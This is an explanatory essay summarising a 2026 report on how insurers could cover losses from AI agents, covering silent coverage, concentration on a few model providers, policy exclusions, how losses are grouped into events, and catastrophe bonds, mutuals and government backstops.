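Most AI risk currently sits in insurance policies that don't mention it, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), a report whose contributors include insurers, academics and staff of AI companies. The industry calls this silent coverage. If a policy for cyber incidents or professional mistakes neither includes nor excludes AI agents, the insurer may owe money for losses it never priced. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap between them is suggestive at best.

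Trout and colleagues report that accumulation is a serious concern because three foundation model providers are behind more than 80% of deployments. That figure doesn't measure how much money depends on each deployment. They want insurers to model sources of accumulation such as single points of failure, concentrated supply chains and failures that emerge from many agents interacting. The last is the hardest for an insurer to trace. If forty shops' agents all order too much after a storm warning, no supplier has failed and no agent has malfunctioned, and it is unclear who would have a valid claim.

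Insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies. In the United States, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for the industry, has offered optional clauses since January 2026 that remove generative AI claims from general liability policies. Other insurers are beginning to offer explicit cover, but Trout and colleagues describe it as early and inconsistent. They advise insurers to write clear cover for agents and, for now, to exclude accumulation risks that nobody can insure, such as failures of upstream model providers. Under such a policy, the pet-shop chain might be able to claim if its own agent misread an invoice, but it could not claim if the provider's faulty update made every customer's agent misread invoices.

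The exclusion is reasonable for an insurer that wants to stay solvent, but it leaves firms uninsured against the losses that this kind of planning is about. A firm should therefore check its policy against its dependency map and mark each shared layer as covered, capped or excluded, because the policy may pay only for failures the firm could have afforded without insurance.

Caps and exclusions also depend on what counts as one failure. Suppose a thief sends the same forged invoice to 500 firms whose agents run on four different models. An insurer might call this one attack and apply the lower limit for a shared failure, while the firms might call it 500 separate mistakes. Trout and colleagues suggest that contracts name the factor that joins losses into a single event. The choice of factor matters a great deal for agents because, in the same incident, a shared message, model and tool can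 each link a different group of firms.

Better information would let insurers cover more. Trout and colleagues want insurers to share a database of incidents, track how much of their business depends on each leading AI model, and commission catastrophe models for AI like those for storms. Agents change too fast for past claims to be a good guide, so insurers would also set prices by testing each customer's agents, including by deliberately breaking parts of the system. Discounts for backups that work in these tests would give firms a reason to build them. But if every insurer demands the same controls, insurance could make firms more alike, just as regulation could.

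Several arrangements can spread the cost of the largest losses beyond ordinary insurers. A catastrophe bond pays investors interest and lets the issuer keep their money if a specified disaster happens. A mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, could cover the developers of leading models. It would pool risks poorly because it would have only a handful of large members, but they would have a strong reason to inspect one another. A government can also promise to pay losses above a certain amount. It can borrow after a disaster and recover the money over decades, which no private insurer can do on that scale.

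Trout and colleagues propose these arrangements mainly for disasters such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, so the arrangements might not cover a long outage at one provider. In their worst case, a catastrophe does about $100 billion of direct damage but costs several trillion dollars of GDP, because it triggers a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdraw. They compare this withdrawal with the loss of terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. This is a scenario, not a forecast, and the lead author's company, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, stands to gain from a larger market for AI insurance. A sudden withdrawal is still plausible, because after a shared failure every insurer would learn on the same day how much it had at stake.

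If a government guarantee covers losses in the worst years, firms have less reason to pay for independent backups, and model providers have less reason to release updates slowly. The government could require both as a condition of cover, and pay only a fixed share of each loss so that firms bear the rest. It would have to check the backups in advance, ideally by making firms run on them for a day, because after a disaster it would be under heavy pressure to pay every firm, whether or not it had a working backup.
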